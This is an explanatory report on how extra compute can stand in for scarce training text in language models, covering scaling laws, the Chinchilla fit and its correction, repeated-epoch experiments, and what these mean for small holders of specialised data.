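# Trading training data against compute in language models, and what it means for the spread of specialised models

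## What data, compute and specialised models are, and why the trade-off matters

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It takes the start of a passage and computes a probability for every possible next piece. A chatbot uses these probabilities to write its answers one piece at a time. Training a model requires text and computation. Within limits, a developer who is short of text can make up for it with more computation, for instance by training the model on the same text several times. The extent of this trade-off matters most to people who hold a small body of valuable text, such as a hospital's case notes or a manufacturer's test reports, and to anyone who wants to know what those people can build.

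### How a model learns from text

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. An English token is about 0.8 words, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), a study from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a 100,000-word novel is about 125,000 tokens.

The model is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with the incoming tokens. The parameters start at random values. During training, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and an optimisation algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens, a stage developers call pretraining. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *Perplexity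 and Intelligence*, describes it as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, because the better a program predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it.

The score is the loss. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and take its negative natural logarithm; the loss is the average over all tokens. A probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one in thirty costs 3.4. So a model with a loss of 3.4 is about as uncertain, on average, as somebody guessing among thirty equally likely tokens. (That number, *e* raised to the loss, is the perplexity.)

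A model with enough parameters can memorise its training text, so a low loss on that text proves little. Researchers keep some text out of training and measure the loss on it, which is called the validation loss. OpenAI does this with a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on that sample has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

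In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and behave as assistants. Experiments on trading data for compute mostly report loss, so they describe the raw model and only indirectly the usefulness of the finished product.

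An epoch is one full pass over the training text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) limited training to 200 million tokens of web text. For a model with 300 million parameters, extra epochs lowered the validation loss at first and then raised it. A model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of epochs. Both results show overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on the training text by learning details that don't carry over to other text.

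The standard remedy is weight decay. At every step the optimiser also shrinks each parameter by a small fraction, so a parameter stays large only if many examples, rather than a quirk of one passage, keep pushing it up. For their largest models, Kim and colleagues needed about thirty times the usual weight decay, and with it the loss fell steadily as models grew. The rate at which compute replaces data therefore depends partly on how well the training is tuned, and an experiment with default settings can understate it.

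### Counting the compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a training run takes. For a standard model it follows from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens processed D. To make a prediction, the program multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations per parameter per token. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change costs about twice that, because the program has to compute derivatives both for the parameters and for the signals passing between layers. Two plus four is six:

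C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Suppose the developer has only five billion tokens. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines D as unique tokens times epochs, so four epochs over those five billion tokens also count as 20 billion. The compute is the same, but the resulting model may differ, and the exchange rate between compute and data measures the size of that difference.

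The approximation fits real models. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI lists its training data at 16 trillion tokens. The approximation therefore gives 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the listed 3.8 × 10²⁵. It can also be used to estimate how many tokens a model processed in training. Galactica, a science model that Meta released in 2022, has 120 billion parameters, a corpus of 110 billion tokens and a listed compute of 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Its compute and parameter count imply that it processed about 440 billion tokens, so Meta must have run the corpus through the model about four times.

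For a given compute budget, the lowest loss comes at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the formula gives D = √(20C/6), so a developer who quadruples compute needs twice as much text. Many developers deliberately train well past this ratio, since a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. Llama 3 8B has eight billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost a hundred times as many as the ratio implies.

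### Four ways to make a specialised model

A specialised model is one that its developer has trained or adapted mainly for one domain or task, whatever its size. The most direct route is to train it from scratch on domain text. The Allen Institute for AI did this in 2019 with SciBERT, using 3.3 billion tokens of scientific papers, and Galactica is a much larger example. A model trained this way has to learn everything from the domain text, including ordinary grammar, and few fields have enough text for that. At 20 tokens per parameter, an eight-billion-parameter model needs 160 billion tokens. Mathematics has an unusually large literature, but the collection of web mathematics that Kim and colleagues used for a separate test came to 73 billion tokens.

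A developer can instead mix the domain text into general pretraining data. The model learns the language from the general text, so the specialised share can be small, and the developer can repeat it more often than the rest. Bloomberg trained its finance model, BloombergGPT (2023), on about equal parts financial and general text. This approach still requires a full pretraining run.

Continued pretraining takes a base model, a general model that somebody has already trained, and trains it further on domain text with the same next-token objective. It needs far less text than training from scratch, and how much less depends partly on compute. In the mathematics test, Kim and colleagues trained several models on four billion tokens for repeated epochs and averaged the models' predictions. This beat ordinary continued pretraining on all 73 billion tokens.

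Fine-tuning also starts from a base model but uses a small dataset chosen for the task, often worked examples of questions and good answers. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory on the graphics processor is often a tighter limit here than raw compute. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory needed by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on. For example, one layer of a model might hold a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million. LoRA learns two thin matrices, say 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. Together they contain 131,072 trainable numbers, 0.8% as many as in the original matrix. The amount of arithmetic falls by only about a third, because every token still has to pass through the frozen parameters in both directions.

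Here is what 6ND gives for a model of eight billion parameters. The token counts are illustrative.

| Route | Starts from | Domain text | Compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch | Random values | 160 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10²¹ |
| Mixed into pretraining | Random values | 5 billion of 160 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10²¹ |
| Continued pretraining | Base model | 5 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
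| Fine-tuning | Base model | 10 million tokens, 3 epochs | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Base model | 10 million tokens, 3 epochs | about 1 × 10¹⁸ |

The last three rows leave out the compute used to train the base model. For Llama 3 8B, that was about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, some 500,000 times as much as the fine-tuning run. Meta did this training once and published the parameters, so everybody who adapts the model can use what it learned from 15 trillion tokens of other people's text without repeating the computation.

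### Compute is growing faster than text

Kim and colleagues put the growth of pretraining compute at about 4-fold a year and the growth of web text at 1.03-fold. The text figure matches the growth in internet users, but Villalobos and colleagues found conflicting evidence on the growth of the web itself and settled on a range of 0 to 10% a year. The compute figure now looks slightly low, because Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, has the training compute of frontier language models growing 5-fold a year since 2020. That pace may not last, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. But even if the growth of training compute slowed to that rate, under the square-root rule developers would want about 1.6 times as much text each year, which is still much faster than web text is growing.

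Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They multiplied the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index by about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, assumed four bytes per token, and simulated the uncertainties. They judged 10 to 40% of this text good enough to train on after removing duplicates, then adjusted the estimate upwards by at most a factor of five because developers can use text more than once. In the summary that accompanied the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) gave the effective stock as about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

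They expected a single training run to use all of it some time between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training smaller models for longer brings the date forward, to 2027 if developers exceed the 20-to-1 ratio by a factor of five. This is still the standard estimate (Xu and colleagues rely on it in June 2026), and it fits newer compute figures reasonably well. The largest run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundredfold increase, would take until 2028 if compute grows 5-fold a year and until 2030 if it grows 2.5-fold.

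Some researchers think training text is already in short supply. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states that frontier compute budgets exceed the supply of unique high-quality internet text. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a 2026 model would have enough data but a 2028 model would need 4.5 times what is available. A rough calculation supports the post's view that there is still enough. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run the size of Grok 4 needs about 41 trillion tokens. If 10 to 40% of the indexed web counts as high-quality, it supplies 51 to 204 trillion. But the margin at the low end is thin, and a stricter definition of "high-quality" would remove it.

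The forecast has been wrong before. Its 2022 version had high-quality text running out by 2024. The date moved because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as good as books and papers or better, and because models turned out to tolerate several epochs of training on the same text. How well models tolerate this repetition is a measure of how well compute replaces data, so any estimate of when text will run out already includes a guess at how much compute can make up for missing data. Developers can also hold the text fixed and enlarge the model. In a toy calculation from a fitted scaling law (a formula that predicts loss from model size and data), Villalobos and colleagues found that this gives the equivalent of up to a hundredfold more compute before the gains level off.

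All this concerns general text, most of it in the web's largest languages. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, which would be about seven trillion tokens of the indexed web. A single hospital or engineering firm has far less than that, and has always had a shortage rather than facing one from 2028.

### Who could build one, and who would notice

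If compute can replace data, will anyone with a small, valuable dataset be able to build a capable model, and will others find out?

When a dataset is small, even a large increase in compute to make up for the lack of data leaves the training run far below the frontier. For example, training a model ten times larger for sixteen epochs on the five billion tokens from the table raises the compute 160-fold, to 3.8 × 10²² FLOP. That is still a thousandth of what Llama 3.1 took in 2024. Very large training runs are hard to hide, but a regulator who watches only for those would miss a run of this size.

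Compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when EU officials drafted the AI Act, and tracked capability fairly well. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data and on distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs, and the rules often leave out the compute these use. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment from December 5, 2026, backslashN cited Anthropic's disclosure that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and worried that agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may already be out of date. Another user replied that the disclosure covers most of the company's 2026 models, so the strongest may well have used more.

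## What fitted scaling laws say about replacing data with compute

Researchers can estimate the price of missing text without training a large model. They train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fit a formula to the losses, and use it to work out how much larger a model must be to make up for a smaller dataset. Most work on the question uses the formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to over 400 models. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built to test it:

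L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are the parameter and token counts, as before. The other five letters are fitted constants.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because language is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be certain, for example, what follows "she ordered a". A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink. Both are around 0.35, so doubling the parameters cuts the first term by only about a fifth, and doubling the text cuts the second by a little over a fifth.

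Because the two penalties add up, a developer with less text can reach the same loss by enlarging the model until the size penalty has fallen by as much as the data penalty has risen. The size penalty can't fall below zero, though, so a larger model can replace only so much text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the formula also assumes every token is unique. Text that the model reads more than once needs a different formula.

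### How the constants changed

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls predictably as models grow. They advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much text. On that advice, developers would rarely run short of text, since a hundredfold increase in compute calls for only 3.2 times as much. Developers followed the advice, with OpenAI training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens and DeepMind training the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same amount.

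Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute. They reached this by training models of fixed size for four different lengths, comparing models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, and fitting the formula above. To test the result, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

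Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it during a run so that the model settles. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all models and took losses from partway through the runs, before the learning rate had come down. Those losses were higher than the models would have reached in runs planned to end at that point. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made training on less text look worse than it is and contributed to the advice to favour larger models. Most of the 2020 models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) lists later attempts to reconcile the two results. These attempts also looked at how Kaplan's team left the embedding table (the parameters that turn tokens into numbers) out of the parameter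 count. The paper's own tests support the Chinchilla advice.

The Chinchilla paper contained a mistake that affects estimates of how much compute is needed to replace data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the paper's results from a published chart, reading each run's model size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. The published constants fitted these points badly. They also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, a ratio their other two methods supported. The reported uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

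There were two causes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to shift the data penalty by about 13%. The original team had also averaged the errors during fitting when they should have summed them, and this made the fitting program stop too early, as they later confirmed. Using 240 of the reconstructed points, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

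These constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods, but they are still rough. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Cutting the data at equal loss

Take a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, which needs 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Its size penalty is 0.160 and its data penalty 0.153, so its loss is 2.131. Write R for the two penalties together, here 0.314. To keep the loss where it is while D falls, N has to satisfy

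A/N^α = R − B/D^β

which gives

N = [A / (R − B/D^β)]^(1/α), with compute C = 6ND.

With half the text, the data penalty rises to 0.197. That leaves 0.116 for the size penalty, and the model needs 25.3 billion parameters to get down to it. A model 2.5 times larger on half the text takes 1.26 times the compute. With a quarter of the text the data penalty is 0.254, the size penalty has to fall to 0.059, and the model needs 176 billion parameters and 4.4 times the compute. Every row of this table has the same predicted loss:

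| Tokens (billions) | Parameters (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute, relative to 200 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 501 | 5 | 100 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 100 | 25.3 | 4 | 1.26 |
| 50 | 176 | 0.28 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 651 | 0.06 | 13 |
| 30 | 85,000 | 0.0004 | about 1,300 |

At 28.2 billion tokens the data penalty alone equals R, so below that no model is large enough.

The first cuts in training data add little compute because 20 tokens per parameter is almost exactly the ratio that reaches this loss with the least compute. Near that ratio, a model trained on 1% less text has to be about 1% larger, so the compute hardly changes. Each further cut adds more compute than the one before. Halving the data from 200 billion tokens to 100 billion adds 26% to the compute, and halving it again to 50 billion multiplies the compute by 3.5.

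These multiples don't depend much on scale, because the ratio between the two penalties in any model that starts out compute-optimal depends only on α and β. Halving the text therefore requires about 1.26 times the compute for small and large models alike, and the limit is always about a seventh of the original text. A firm with five billion tokens, read once, could at best match what a compute-optimal model learns from about 36 billion, however much compute it used. Measured in compute, that is a 56-fold gain, the same order of magnitude as the hundredfold gain that Villalobos and colleagues found in their toy calculation.

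The formula also shows how much extra compute the 2020 advice led to. The most compute-efficient way to reach Gopher's predicted loss is to train a model of about 47 billion parameters on 890 billion tokens, which takes half of Gopher's compute. DeepMind had in effect used twice the compute to train on a third of the text, though it wasn't trying to save text.

These estimates are less reliable for the quartered dataset than for the halved one. The original runs covered models of up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The halved dataset needs a model 1.6 times larger than any of those, which is a modest extrapolation. The quartered dataset needs one eleven times larger, with only 0.28 tokens per parameter, and there is direct evidence that the formula fails at such low ratios. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the formula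 could not match them. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute, for unknown reasons. If very large models trained on very little text normally behave this way, quartering the data takes more than 4.4 times the compute, and the minimum amount of data is above 28 billion tokens.

The choice of constants matters too. With the original Chinchilla constants, unrounded, halving the text in the example takes 1.6 times the compute and quartering it takes 12 times, so correcting the fit made data look much easier to replace. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) made an independent fit, using a different collection of text and a newer model design. Its constants look quite different (α is 0.283 and β is 0.435), but in the same example they give nearly the same compute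 multiples as the replication, 1.28 for half the text and 4.2 for a quarter, with a limit of 24 billion tokens. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the paper's models had at most 600 million parameters, so its fit must be extrapolated even further to reach this example.

A different formula might give different estimates. The Chinchilla law treats the effects of too few parameters and too little text as independent. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a version in which the two interact. Both versions fitted one large set of training runs almost perfectly overall, but the Chinchilla form had about three times as much error when predicting larger models. The lower half of the table depends on such predictions, since it covers larger models trained on scarce text. It is therefore fair to estimate that halving the data takes about a quarter more compute, but the figures for deeper cuts are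 guesses.

### Using more text to make a smaller model

The top row of the table shows the reverse exchange. A model with five billion parameters reaches the same loss as the one with ten billion if it trains on 501 billion tokens, 2.5 times as much text. Training then takes 25% more compute, but using the model takes half as much. The extra training compute is 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and at two operations per parameter, the smaller model saves 10¹⁰ FLOP on each token of use. It therefore uses less compute overall after about 300 billion tokens of use, which a popular chatbot processes quickly.

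Developers call this over-training, but it isn't a flaw in the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio is best only for the training budget. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is an extreme case. According to the replication's constants, a model with 34 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens would have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute, but it would have needed four times as much compute to run.

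That calculation goes well beyond the 500 billion tokens of the original runs, and Meta used different text. But the formula seems to extrapolate better to plentiful text than to scarce text. Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues in which the Chinchilla approach's predictions stayed reliable far above 20 tokens per parameter.

Someone with a small dataset doesn't have enough text to over-train a model this way, but an over-trained base model suits them well. Fine-tuning compute grows with the number of parameters, so a small, strong model takes less compute to adapt, as well as to run, than a larger one.

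### How better algorithms shift the curve

So far the training method has stayed the same. A better method reaches a given loss with fewer parameters, less text or both, and so shifts the whole equal-loss curve down. One way to write this is to let each parameter do the work of g parameters under the old method, and each token the work of h tokens:

L = E + A/(gN)^α + B/(hD)^β

If a new method doubles h, the model with 10 billion parameters needs 100 billion tokens instead of 200 billion, which halves its training compute. If a different method doubles g, a model with five billion parameters can perform as well using the original 200 billion tokens, which also halves the compute. The developers of both methods would report that training had become twice as efficient, but only doubling h reduces the text needed. For a hospital with a fixed collection of case notes, doubling h is like having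 twice as many notes, while doubling g gives the same benefit as buying more compute.

The usual estimates of algorithmic progress don't make this distinction. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used over 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The eight-month estimate is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had not been evaluated on the same tests, and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. Both estimates measure savings in compute, so a sixfold gain could mean that developers need a sixth of the text, or a sixth of the parameters and the same amount of text.

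Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, came closer to separating the sources of progress. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

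The 12-fold gain came from better selection of text, and does not mean that training needs 12 times less data. Developers collected more web pages and filtered them better, which requires a large pool of text. A hospital with few notes would have even fewer left after filtering them as strictly.

If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is well below sixfold. The comparison is loose because the periods and tests differ, but the size of the training runs may explain part of the gap. Some improvements help mainly in large runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: a design might save 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP and make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Most specialised models are at the small end of that range, so their builders have probably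 gained less from recent algorithms than the frontier estimates suggest, at least when they train from scratch.

### What OpenAI's loss record can and cannot separate

The most striking recent evidence of progress in pretraining is the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code, which Pachocki published in November 2026. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to that model, perplexity fell from about 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.1. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these figures and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, a sevenfold acceleration.

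On the worked example's curve, the developer could lower the loss of 2.131 by 0.05 by training the same model on 2.9 times as much text, by training a model with 29 billion parameters on the same text, or by finding a method that makes each token worth 2.9 old ones, with everything else unchanged. All three would give the same point on a chart of loss against time, though only the new method would make each token more useful. An outsider would need the size of each model, the number of unique tokens and the number of epochs to tell them apart. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart plotted against training compute. Even that would show only how much compute OpenAI had saved, because compute is the product of parameters and tokens, and many combinations give the same total.

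The cause of the 2026 acceleration is also in dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks the default explanation should be that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up on compute. That fits the earlier flat stretch described in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to later stages of training. If gw is right, much of the sudden fall in loss came from ordinary extra compute, and a developer with little text can learn nothing from it about replacing data.

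Some of the pattern may come from the measurement. The test sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports a worry that OpenAI had not corrected for a change of tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, after GPT-4. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer and each is harder to predict. An uncorrected change would have raised the later losses, so it could have hidden progress before 2026 but would not explain the fall that followed. The choice of training text might explain some of that fall. The test sample is code, and a model trained on a larger share of code will predict code better even if its training was no more efficient.

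Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem. Kaplan answered with Anthropic's loss curve, in a post that credits algorithms more than compute for recent gains in capability. But as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's tokeniser cuts text into more pieces per word. That lowers the loss per token without making the model better.

The loss record also doesn't match what the models can do. Two capability indexes show no similar break in 2026, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

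To measure how much text a new method saves, a developer would have to train models with both the old and new methods, at several sizes and on several amounts of text, and fit the formula to each method's results. A simpler test is to keep the text fixed, add compute and see where the loss stops falling.

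## Experiments that repeat a fixed body of text

The simplest way to use extra compute on scarce text is to train on it again. The limits in the previous section came from a formula that assumes the model reads each token once, so a model might learn more from a small dataset by repeating it. Most work on this question starts from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models on subsets of a public collection of web text. The models had 10 million to 9 billion parameters, and some were trained for as many as 1,500 epochs.

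### The four-epoch rule

Muennighoff and colleagues kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the token count with a smaller number, the effective data D′. They assumed that a model learns a little less from each reading than from the one before, by a constant fraction δ. A dataset of U unique tokens is then worth U on the first reading, (1 − δ)U on the second, (1 − δ)²U on the third and so on. With R for the number of extra epochs (two epochs means R = 1), the sum is approximately

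D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

R\* is a fitted constant, and it came out at 15.4. Each reading is therefore worth about 6% less than the one before.

| Epochs | Worth of the dataset, as a multiple of U | Worth of the last epoch, relative to fresh text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0 |

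By this formula, a firm with five billion tokens could get the equivalent of 18.6 billion from four epochs, but no more than 82 billion from any number of epochs. The fortieth epoch uses as much compute as the first but adds only a twelfth as much. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the result as negligible harm up to about four epochs, useful gains up to about 16 and none after 40.

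The best evidence for the four-epoch rule comes from two models with 8.7 billion parameters. One was trained on 178 billion unique tokens for one epoch, and the other on 44 billion unique tokens for four epochs. The second model's validation loss was only 0.5% higher. In a separate test on 19 language tasks, repeating the data for up to about four epochs made no significant difference to the performance of models with 4.2 billion parameters.

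A half-percent difference in loss matters more than it seems, because at this scale loss falls very slowly as text is added. The study's own constants imply that the model trained for four epochs did about as well as one trained on 150 billion fresh tokens, so the repeated tokens were worth roughly 80% as much as new ones. Repetition is therefore still very useful to anyone who can't get new text.

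Some runs in the experiments, including models trained for 44 epochs, got worse partway through. The formula can't capture this, because it treats extra epochs as useless at worst. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded from the fit any runs that had clearly deteriorated, and expected suitable regularisation to prevent the problem. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) reports the same overfitting on 10 to 100 million unique tokens. At a fixed model size, validation loss reached its lowest point after 9 to 14 epochs and then rose.

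Before that point, the gains on a small dataset can be large. Muennighoff and colleagues used 100 million tokens, about as much Basque or Punjabi text as remains in a public web collection after filtering, and more than halved the loss by adding both parameters and epochs. Reaching the lowest loss took around 7,000 times as much compute as training the best one-epoch model.

They also tested whether cleaning a dataset and then repeating what is left improves a model. Task scores improved when they kept only the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and trained on it about twice. Removing passages that overlapped with others and training on the remainder four times did not improve the scores. They recommend filtering only noisy datasets, so a firm whose reports are already clean has little reason to throw any away.

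### When repetition does damage

Lovelace and colleagues put the harm into the formula. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. They first fitted the Chinchilla formula to the one-epoch runs alone, then used it to predict the longer runs as if every repeated token were new. The gap between that prediction and the measured loss is the damage from repetition. Their simplest description of it needs one constant, P:

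L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

In this formula, repeated tokens count in full as data, but each extra epoch adds a penalty to the loss equal to a coefficient, P, times the number of parameters per unique token. The fitted value of P is 0.023. For a model with 250 million parameters, the usual size for five billion tokens, training for four epochs adds 0.023 × 3 × 0.05 = 0.003 to the loss. For a model with eight billion parameters trained on the same text, it adds 0.11. The larger model may still be the better choice, since the part of its loss that depends on model size is about 0.4 lower, but the four-epoch rule no longer applies to it.

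With this one constant, the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in loss among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula refitted to the same runs.

The one-constant penalty grows in proportion to the number of extra epochs, but the measured damage grew faster. A version with four constants puts the exponent on R at about 1.7, so doubling the extra epochs roughly triples the damage. It is unclear how general this is. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same version to the 2023 runs, the exponent was 1.04, which makes the growth almost linear. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters with a different optimiser and found that damage follows R × N/U with an exponent of 1.07. All three sets of runs support the penalty's basic form, but damage accelerates sharply only in the runs by Lovelace and colleagues,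 which used two related collections of web text.

A formula can fit past runs well and still lead to poor choices for new ones, so Lovelace and colleagues also tested the settings each formula favoured. For three combinations of text and compute, they used each formula to find the model size and number of epochs with the lowest predicted loss, then trained those models. The table gives the resulting perplexity, where lower is better.

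| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chinchilla | 2023 formula | Lovelace and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280M parameters, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390M, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

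The fitted constants explain the result in the last row. Chinchilla's choice processes over three times as many tokens as the model of 2.2 billion parameters, which lowers its data penalty by 0.24, but its smaller size raises its loss by 0.14. Repetition then adds 0.37 to its loss, compared with 0.14 for the larger model. Its predicted loss is therefore 0.13 higher than the larger model's, and the measured gap, converted from perplexity to loss, is 0.14.

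The last two rows use the same amount of text, and the last has twice the compute. Under the Chinchilla advice, doubling the compute made the model worse, from 18.95 to 20.44. The 2023 formula had the same problem. Even the new formula ran into it a little later: with 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP it led to a model of five billion parameters trained for two epochs, which reached only 18.16. So on 500 million tokens, at ordinary settings, extra compute stopped helping somewhere around 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a budget well within reach of a small company. (Much stronger weight decay moves that point further out.)

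### Larger models or more epochs

Someone with a fixed dataset and extra compute has to choose between a larger model and more epochs. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting most of the extra compute into epochs. Lovelace and colleagues recommend the reverse, and in an appendix they trace the disagreement to how Muennighoff and colleagues fitted their formula.

The 2023 formula discounts parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique text in the same way as repeated tokens. The constant is 5.3 for these surplus parameters and 15.4 for repeated tokens. A lower constant means a faster loss of value, so the formula favours adding epochs over adding parameters. But the team fitted the underlying Chinchilla constants to data points that Hoffmann and colleagues had obtained on the same web collection with different preprocessing and training code, not to its own runs.

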